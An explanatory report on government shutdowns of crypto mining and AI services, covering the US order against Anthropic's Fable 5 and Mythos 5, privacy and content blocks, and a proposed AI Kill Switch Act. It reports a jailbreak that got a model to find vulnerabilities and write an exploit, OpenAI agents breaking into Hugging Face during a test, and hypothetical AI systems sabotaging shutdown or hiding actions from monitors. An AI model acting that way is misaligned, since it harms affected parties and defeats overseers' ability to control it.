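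By contrast, power company staff and police visited a woman who had declared her small mines and paid the required tax, and told her to stop. One officer laughed and said they had found her because she had declared the mines. Undeclared mines that she knew of kept running. A count of closures would therefore include many people who had tried to obey the law. The government also had a political reason to expose Nazarbayev's allies, which may explain why it acted against owners who had previously been untouchable.

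Kazakhstan introduced a licensing law in 2023 instead of banning mining entirely. By June 2026 its share of world mining had fallen to about 1.6%. The crackdown, electricity rationing, and rules on where miners must sell their coins probably all contributed to the decline.

Iran banned mining for four months in May 2021 during power cuts, but its share of global mining in the Cambridge data was still 3.1% in August. The reported share had fallen to 0.1% by January 2022, although miners may have been hiding their locations. Philpot estimates that Iran's hash rate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026, and he blames damage to the electricity system. The internet blackout that began the same day could also have stopped mines, since even small ones need a connection. However, the hash rate was still about 2 EH/s in June, after the government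 had restored the internet.

That same month, Iranian authorities said illegal mining was straining the grid and offered rewards for tips (Combs, 2026, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*). Luxor's estimate may be missing many hidden miners. Miners may also be a convenient group for officials to blame when a damaged grid can't meet demand.

Kosovo banned mining in January 2022 during an energy emergency, and police seized hundreds of machines within days. Much of the mining was in the mainly Serb north, where many residents had not paid for electricity for about two decades. Free power made mining there very profitable, and the government had little control over the area.

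### Regional bans and power cuts in 2025 and 2026

Russia restricts mining by region. It legalised registered mining in 2024 but limited it in ten regions until March 2031 because of electricity shortages, according to BTC-ECHO's *Russland verbietet Bitcoin Mining bis 2032*. It later imposed year-round bans in southern Irkutsk and parts of Buryatia and Transbaikal. The latest order, which took effect on 15 August 2026, bans mining in Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk until the end of 2032. Realtid's *Kremls elräkning styr nu bitcoin* reports that the order also prohibits taking part in a mining pool.

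Mining uses about 1 gigawatt on Moscow's grid, so the ban should leave more power for other kinds of computing. The energy ministry expects data centres in the region to have a capacity of 3.6 gigawatts by 2032, or 17% of peak demand. It is too early to say how many miners have stopped. Analysts expect some to move to the United States, Kazakhstan or elsewhere in Central Asia.

Irkutsk has had restrictions for longer. Electricity consumption there fell by 5.9% in 2025, but prosecutors said the region still attracted miners and that illegal mines were hard to find, according to SIA.ru's *Эпоха домашнего майнинга закончилась*. The fall could have other causes, such as milder weather or less industrial activity.

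Venezuela reaffirmed its nationwide mining ban in May 2026, but its estimated hash rate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. An analyst Philpot quotes thinks the state runs most of the country's mines and enforces the ban against private miners who use the household grid. If so, the rise isn't evidence that enforcement has failed.

A power company can precisely control how much electricity large mines receive, but it may lose revenue by restricting them. During a drought in 2026, Ethiopia's state utility limited miners to 75% of their usual supply, then 50%, then 23%, according to InternetUA's *31 криптоферма залишилася без колишніх обсягів енергії* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Only 31 mines were operating, so the utility knew whom to cut off. But miners had provided 35% of its revenue the year before, and a utility that depends so heavily on a few customers has a strong incentive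 to resist a permanent ban.

### Financial and compute-intensive services compared

In the table below, D marks cells based mainly on data or documented cases, and R marks cells based mainly on reasoning. Almost all the evidence on computing comes from mining, so applying it to AI requires further reasoning.

| | Financial services | Compute-intensive services |
|---|---|---|
| Control points | Banks, payment firms, licences and staff (D) | Power companies, grid operators and the sites themselves (D) |
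| Detectability | High for licensed firms, low for transfers between individuals (D) | High for large sites on the public grid, lower for small or off-grid ones (D) |
| Speed of compliance | Days for Indian gaming companies, years for Chinese lenders (D) | About five weeks for much of China's mining (D) |
| Ease of moving | Easy for customers, harder for a firm that needs a new bank and licence (R) | Weeks or months to move mining machines (D), but perhaps minutes to send AI work to a spare data centre (R) |
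| Substitutes | Peer-to-peer trading and foreign sites (D) | Mines in other countries keep Bitcoin running (D), and AI users could turn to another provider (R) |
| State institutions that matter most | Financial regulator and courts (R) | Grid operator and local officials (R) |

The speeds of these shutdowns are not directly comparable. Indian gaming companies only had to stop taking stakes, while the five weeks in China include the time provincial governments took to issue their own orders. A power company can shut down a single mine immediately by disconnecting it. China's peer-to-peer lenders took longer partly because they owed money to savers, whereas a mine has no such debts.

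Small operations are harder to detect in both columns. Nigeria's banks could miss trades between individuals, and a power company that can easily spot a 100-megawatt mine may miss a few machines in a flat, especially if someone has paid its staff not to look. Mining has a public hash rate, which gives outsiders a rough check on whether a ban has worked. AI computing has no equivalent, so a researcher checking whether an AI service had closed would depend more on electricity records and inspections.

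The row on moving matters most for AI and has the least evidence. Bitcoin miners had to ship their machines and find new sites with power. An AI company with spare capacity abroad could avoid both steps, but one whose foreign data centres were full would have to wait for new chips and buildings, probably longer than a miner would.

The last row is marked as reasoning because no study has tested which institutions predict success against either kind of service. Some cases suggest that the relevant institutions differ. India's Supreme Court reversed a central bank order against exchanges, while the mining cases here depended on whether power companies and local officials enforced the orders. A country could have excellent financial regulators and a corrupt electricity company, or the reverse. National scores for government effectiveness also miss differences within a country. Inner Mongolia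 acted four days after the central government's statement, while Sichuan took four weeks.

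## AI services that governments have ordered offline

Governments have also acted against AI services themselves, which is more direct evidence about AI than mining bans. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic, an American developer, to take its two newest models offline worldwide in under five hours. Other governments have mostly restricted foreign chatbots within their own borders, and the companies have usually restored service within weeks by changing their products.

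### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block answers to risky requests.

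Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Events then moved quickly:

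| Friday 12 June, Eastern Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, by an official's account |
| 1:00 pm | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| About 10:00 pm | Users lost access to Fable 5 |

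The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Both accounts could be true if the earlier calls were about the jailbreak and officials hadn't yet described it as a threat to national security.

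They agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials asked. The 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 pm, and the models stayed online until after the letter arrived. The government's informal attempt therefore failed and its later formal one succeeded in less than five hours, but a list of shutdowns would include only the formal attempt.

### What Commerce ordered and what Anthropic did

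Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any foreign person, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not tell the company to switch the models off. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, Reuters reported in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

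The order covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models.

The order banned access only for foreigners, but Anthropic suspended it for everyone because the ban took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, since a French student in Boston has an American address. A cryptocurrency exchange, which unlike Anthropic already has its customers' identity documents, would have found the order easier to follow.

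With more time, the company could presumably have reopened the models to customers who proved they were American, so it is unclear how much of the outage inside the United States was unavoidable. The breadth of the outage probably suited the government, which had asked for a complete withdrawal that afternoon.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it was complying but disagreed with the decision. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers lost access only to the newest models.

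### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had and what would persuade him to restore access.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained offline. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 this way, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order took effect, Lutnick ended the requirement for both models, and Anthropic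 restored Fable 5 the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models for testing, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

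Nobody outside the talks knows which of these concessions mattered. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complains that the two sides settled the matter in private letters and published no standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. Other developers can't tell from the case what would get their own models shut down or restored.

The shutdown was almost completely effective during those 18 days because the models ran only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and no one else could run a copy. Customers could switch to older Claude models or to rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but these were weaker substitutes if the new model was as capable as both sides believed. Some people who lost access were using the new model for defence, and CEPA argues that the order hurt these defenders, although it was meant to stop attackers.

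### The dispute over the facts

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It later tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

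These tests are good evidence that the jailbreak did not reveal anything dangerous, although the company ran them in its own defence. They are weaker evidence that a similar technique couldn't unlock more, and officials were presumably worried that one could. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because none reached the level of Mythos. On that view, comparing what the models did in one test is a poor measure of the risk, because only Mythos had much more to unlock. But the government hasn't published any evidence that the jailbreak went further than Anthropic said.

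An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had named it a "supply chain risk". Some critics saw the June order as further punishment. Others blamed Anthropic's marketing. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

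### The dispute over the law

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

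Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

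Both depend on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein finds the government's position partly plausible. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fit the definition of technology fairly well. Some of its answers might fit too, if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item such as a hacking tool.

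Critics reply that a user never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the software stays on American servers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

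The government could answer that foreign users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing. Under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

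The order was also much wider than the risk it was supposed to address. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick also applied the requirement to Canadians and Britons. A control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis, but it wouldn't have affected ordinary users. The shutdown therefore depended on the weakest part of the government's legal argument.

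No court ruled on the order's legality while the models were offline. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later. In November 2026 the department claimed a related power over remote access to advanced chips, again departing from its earlier advice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

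### Data-protection orders in Italy and South Korea

In the first well-known case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages.

As in the American case, the Garante's order did not mention closing the service. But a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. The Garante then published conditions that included a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to reopen on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

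The block was easy to get around because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for avoiding censorship rose. Output may have recovered because programmers started using VPNs or because they went back to working without ChatGPT. In either case, OpenAI complied fully with the government, but the block reduced these programmers' output only briefly.

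In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored it. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, but DeepSeek's website reportedly still worked.

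DeepSeek complied more readily in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 on the privacy regulator's recommendation. People who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Chinese company without their consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after about ten weeks, once DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

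OpenAI wanted to keep selling subscriptions across Europe, where other regulators were following the case and fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. DeepSeek, by contrast, had few assets in Italy that the country's data protection authority could seize. The company also publishes its models' weights, so other companies can offer the same models even where its own app is unavailable.

### Blocks on Grok

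In January 2026 three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked it first, on 10 January, and Malaysia's communications regulator followed a day later. The Malaysian regulator had already warned the company, whose safeguards relied largely on users reporting abuse, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

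The governments lifted the blocks when the company promised better safeguards. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by 26 January, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). That article also lists Indonesia, but The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) dates Indonesia's decision to 1 February. Indonesia's approval was conditional. Marketing-Interactive reported that officials said they would keep testing the safeguards and could reimpose the ban.

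These blocks were less complete than the American shutdown. Grok was also part of X, which stayed online, and The Guardian reported during the bans that people in Malaysia and Indonesia could still use it there. People could also get around the blocks with a VPN. The company still gave the governments what they wanted, or at least promised to, much as X did for Brazil when it was blocked there in 2024. An incomplete block can pressure a company that wants to keep its users in a country.

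Britain faced the same scandal but did not block Grok. Ofcom would have needed a court order, whereas the three governments that blocked it could act through a ministry or regulator within days. The product and the offence were the same, so the contrast is consistent with the idea that legal procedure affects how often governments attempt shutdowns. However, Britain also had other reasons for caution. The US State Department, for example, had threatened it over its treatment of X.

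A government can also restrict part of a chatbot's output. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but most of the service remained available.

### Standing blocks and quiet withdrawals

In some countries, foreign chatbots have never been freely available. China's national filtering system blocks ChatGPT, and since 2023 China has required public AI services to go through official checks before launch. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store shortly before this requirement took effect.

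When an AI service is unavailable in a country, it is often unclear whether the government or the company is responsible. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic prohibits access to its products from within China. If ChatGPT won't load in Beijing, the cause may be the government's filter, OpenAI's policy or both. The Chinese block would remain if OpenAI changed its policy, but China never shut down a working ChatGPT service.

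China's own developers have also switched off features without any published order. Bloomberg reported that chatbots from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance exams in June 2025. Some told users this was to keep the exams fair. Syria and Iraq have shut down whole networks for the same purpose. The Chinese approach was far less disruptive because the developers could disable one feature and leave the rest of the service running.

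### Bans on official use

Recent headlines about governments banning AI often describe restrictions much narrower than a forced shutdown. On 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices, which support the prime minister and the ministries, blocked the ChatGPT and Claude websites on their employees' computers to protect sensitive information. According to Infobae's *Gobierno de Suecia bloqueó ChatGPT y Claude en los computadores* (2026), some staff could still use the same models through a Swedish platform with a government contract. Both services remained available to everyone else in Sweden.

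A week earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had published an order removing DeepSeek from the systems of civilian agencies. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* reports that the order had been in force since the end of July. The government was acting as a customer in both cases, and neither order made a service unavailable to the public.

In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep children off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in the Hindustan Times about a month later, mentions no ruling. The federal government stopped Anthropic's models in less than a day because it didn't have to ask a judge first.

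### How the cases compare with the predictors

The table includes restrictions on public access but not bans on official use. "Intermediate" means a country holds competitive elections but has weaker legal limits on its government than Italy or South Korea.

| Case | Regime type | Control point | Developer | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Democracy | Developer | Domestic | 18 days |
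| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | Democracy | Developer | Foreign | 4 weeks |
| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | Democracy | Developer and app stores | Foreign | No end date |
| South Korea, DeepSeek downloads (2025) | Democracy | Developer and app stores | Foreign | About 10 weeks |
| Indonesia, Grok (2026) | Intermediate | Network operators | Foreign | 3 weeks |
| Malaysia, Grok (2026) | Intermediate | Network operators | Foreign | About 2 weeks |
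| Philippines, Grok (2026) | Intermediate | Network operators | Foreign | Under 2 weeks |
| China, ChatGPT | Autocracy | Network operators | Foreign | Standing |
| China, photo features during exams (2025) | Autocracy | Developer | Domestic | A few days |

Four of the nine cases are from democracies, so low democracy scores, the most consistent predictor of network shutdowns, would not have identified these countries. One of the four is the United States, where the government stopped the country's leading models within hours. V-Dem sharply lowered its rating of the United States for 2025 but still classed it as a democracy.

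Democracies publish more of their orders, and foreign chatbots are more widely available there, so a higher count of known orders doesn't mean that democracies are more likely to shut down AI. China had less reason to issue sudden orders against ChatGPT because it had never allowed the service.

None of the public orders followed a protest, coup or election, the usual triggers for network shutdowns. Regulators cited privacy, sexual images and cybersecurity, and only the Chinese exam restrictions resemble a common type of network shutdown. State ownership of internet providers was irrelevant in the American case because the Commerce Department dealt directly with the developer.

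Jurisdiction over the developer explains the results better. The US Commerce Department could threaten Anthropic's executives with prosecution, so a single letter was enough to make the company withdraw the models for users in every country. Indonesia had no such power over xAI and could only tell domestic networks to block Grok. Very few countries have jurisdiction over a leading AI developer, so few could repeat what the United States did, whatever their institutions. Most countries can also lose a service because of another government's order. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that leaders of the Group of 7, a club of rich democracies, discussed a special channel to restore access for trusted allies.

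Strong courts did not prevent the American order, and they would probably have been too slow to end it. Anthropic was already challenging its Pentagon blacklisting from February and March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the judge called the government's record "slim", about six months later. An 18-day shutdown would end long before a case reached that stage, although a judge can suspend an order sooner in an emergency.

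The courts may have made compliance more likely, because a company that expects fair treatment in court can refuse an informal request, then obey a formal order and challenge it afterwards. Anthropic ignored a spoken demand and obeyed a written order a few hours later, while Bangladesh's telecoms operators cut off the whole country on a minister's spoken instruction. But the written order also came with a threat of criminal penalties, so it is unclear whether Anthropic complied out of respect for the law or fear of punishment.

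### How far the cases can be trusted

Companies or network operators did broadly what the government wanted in six of the seven cases that began with a public order or recommendation, if the partly effective Grok blocks count as successes. The success of the seventh, Italy's order against DeepSeek, is doubtful. Six successes would be weak evidence of high capacity even if the cases were independent, because a true compliance rate of only 61% would still produce six in a row about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The three Grok blocks were closely connected, since they concerned the same scandal at the same company within a week.

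In none of these cases did a government try to shut down an AI service whose developer was determined to keep it running. The companies had strong reasons to cooperate. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. It did not hide its models or move them abroad, and it said it supported giving the government a lawful power to block unsafe ones. OpenAI and xAI wanted to return to the markets they had lost.

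Most of these governments also wanted the company to fix something, so they did not need to keep the service offline for long. The cases provide little evidence about whether a permanent closure would last.

Shutdown orders can also go unreported. "Is informed" letters are normally private, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it the same evening. A company more afraid of its government might have blamed a technical fault, so records of AI shutdowns, like those of network shutdowns, are probably more complete for open countries.

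Cases in which companies comply without an order are even harder to count. If Anthropic had agreed to the 1 pm demand, the withdrawal might have looked like the company's own safety decision. Two weeks later, on 26 June, another American developer released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, as Mayer Brown notes. That company disclosed the request, but it could just as easily have announced a gradual launch without mentioning the government.

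## Legal powers and physical means for stopping AI services

The US government stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026 with an export-control letter, and Italy stopped ChatGPT with privacy law. A few governments now have laws specifically on stopping AI, but these mostly apply to the company that offers a service and don't cover the servers, chips or electricity behind it. A government can still stop a model that runs in a few known data centres under its jurisdiction. It is much less able to do so if the service runs abroad or if anyone can download the model.

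### Laws already in force

*The Law of Stop* examines forty AI laws, standards and company policies and finds that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The other four provide for suspending a service, ending a customer's licence or stopping a flow of illegal content.

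The table compares governments' main powers. The last column lists only the safeguards in the AI or export law itself. Companies may also have rights under a country's general administrative law.

| Power | Who can use it | Against whom | Speed | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | European Commission | The model's developer | No fixed deadline | EU courts can review fines |
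| China: stop a human-like AI service | Internet regulator and other departments | The service's provider | After the provider refuses to correct a problem, or sooner if the case is serious | None in the shutdown provisions |
| South Korea: emergency shutdown | Head of any central government agency | Developers, providers and users | No fixed deadline, but only for imminent harm | Recipient can refuse for "good cause" |
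| Vietnam: suspend or recall a system | Responsible state agency | Presumably the developer or provider | After a serious incident, with no fixed deadline | None in the shutdown provision |
| United States: require an export licence | Commerce Department | The exporting company | Immediately | Company can apply for a licence, but court review is limited |

The European Commission has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can "request" that a developer withdraw a model, and a developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal would take the model off the European market but would not oblige an American developer to turn off its servers in the United States.

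National authorities in the EU can act against individual AI systems that present a risk and break the AI Act's rules. They can give the operator up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system, and can ban it if the operator does too little. That is slow compared with the five hours it took to stop Anthropic's models. The act's rules for high-risk systems also call for a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but the organisation using the system controls it, and no public authority can order anyone to use it.

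China's measures on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop its service and keep the records. Regulators can suspend new registrations, and they can order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct a problem. App stores must remove offending apps. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), which is trivial for a big technology company, so compliance would depend much more on the state's other powers over the company.

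Rules from 2023 give Chinese regulators a similar power to suspend generative AI services in general, usually after warnings and an order to make corrections. If a service comes from abroad, the internet regulator can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which presumably means blocking it.

South Korea's power is broader on paper. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. However, the act doesn't require companies to build a shutdown function, and *The Law of Stop* expresses doubt that a power spread across the whole government would work in a real emergency. The country's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister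 order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. If a system was already running when the law took effect, the authorities can suspend or terminate it even without an incident if they judge that it poses a risk of serious harm. This extra power lasts for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

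The US export-control power is the fastest, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. Just Security explains that the statute expressly allows private notices for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The statute also exempts export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company challenging one would have to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

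The president could instead declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to stop American firms from providing some cloud services to Russia. But Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis for restricting a chatbot. The act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the Commerce Department's private letter. Both the emergency and export powers depend on a foreign connection, so neither would clearly let the government shut down an American company's service if all its users were American.

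Other American measures help officials learn about a dangerous model without letting them stop it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. Neither law gives the office that receives the report any power over the model. A June 2026 executive order sets up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

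Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, brought large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. A minister could perhaps use this power to make a data centre disconnect a dangerous AI system, although the government presented it as a defence against cyberattacks.

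### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, and would let the U.S. secretary of homeland security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test.

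A company would have to meet two thresholds. Developing its system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt.

The secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could issue an order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

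- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these triggers, pursuing an unintended goal, could cover a great deal because the bill sets no minimum level of harm for it. An AI coding assistant that deletes files in the wrong folder might qualify. The main limit is that the response must be proportionate. For example, the secretary could order the company to suspend one account instead of the whole service.

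Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company would carry out the shutdown, since the bill gives the government no direct access to its servers. The process would run as follows:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable after the order | The company complies, preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users and confirms that it has acted |
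| After the company confirms | The government checks compliance through audits, operating data or inspections |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company can ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that request | The secretary decides, and silence counts as refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it |

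A company that defied the order could be penalized up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company that just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restoring the service, so a shutdown could last for months while the court considered the case.

The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic either, because the government objected to a jailbreak researchers had demonstrated. But the bill leaves the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so the government could still use them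 when the bill didn't apply.

The revenue threshold may create another gap. Read literally, the bill would exempt a new model until the year after its release, when officials might know much more about it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, so that model earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could probably fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

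As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though he will then have more influence as chair of the House Democratic caucus.

### Arguments for and against a shutdown power

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to AI systems that can act independently and cause catastrophic harm. A dedicated law could also be fairer than the improvised use of export controls. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch AI models on and off, Congress should set standards and a defined process. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly proposed letting the government block dangerous models based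 on independent assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

*The Law of Stop* offers some evidence that legal gaps matter in practice. It covers 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Two language models classified them separately, and the author settled many of the harder cases. In 972 incidents, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but either the technology or the legal authority was missing, and in 506 it was the legal authority.

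The result depends partly on a rule that treats AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal problem. The legal share falls from 80% to 68% under the strictest alternative calculated. More importantly, most of the incidents concerned harms such as misinformation and biased decisions, which a power over the most advanced models would do little to prevent. In 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision, the missing element was technology. This supports the part of the bill that would make companies maintain a shutdown capability, though 23 of those systems were vehicles or robots.

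The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying a model's development or release, but they don't commit the companies to being able to stop a model that is already running.

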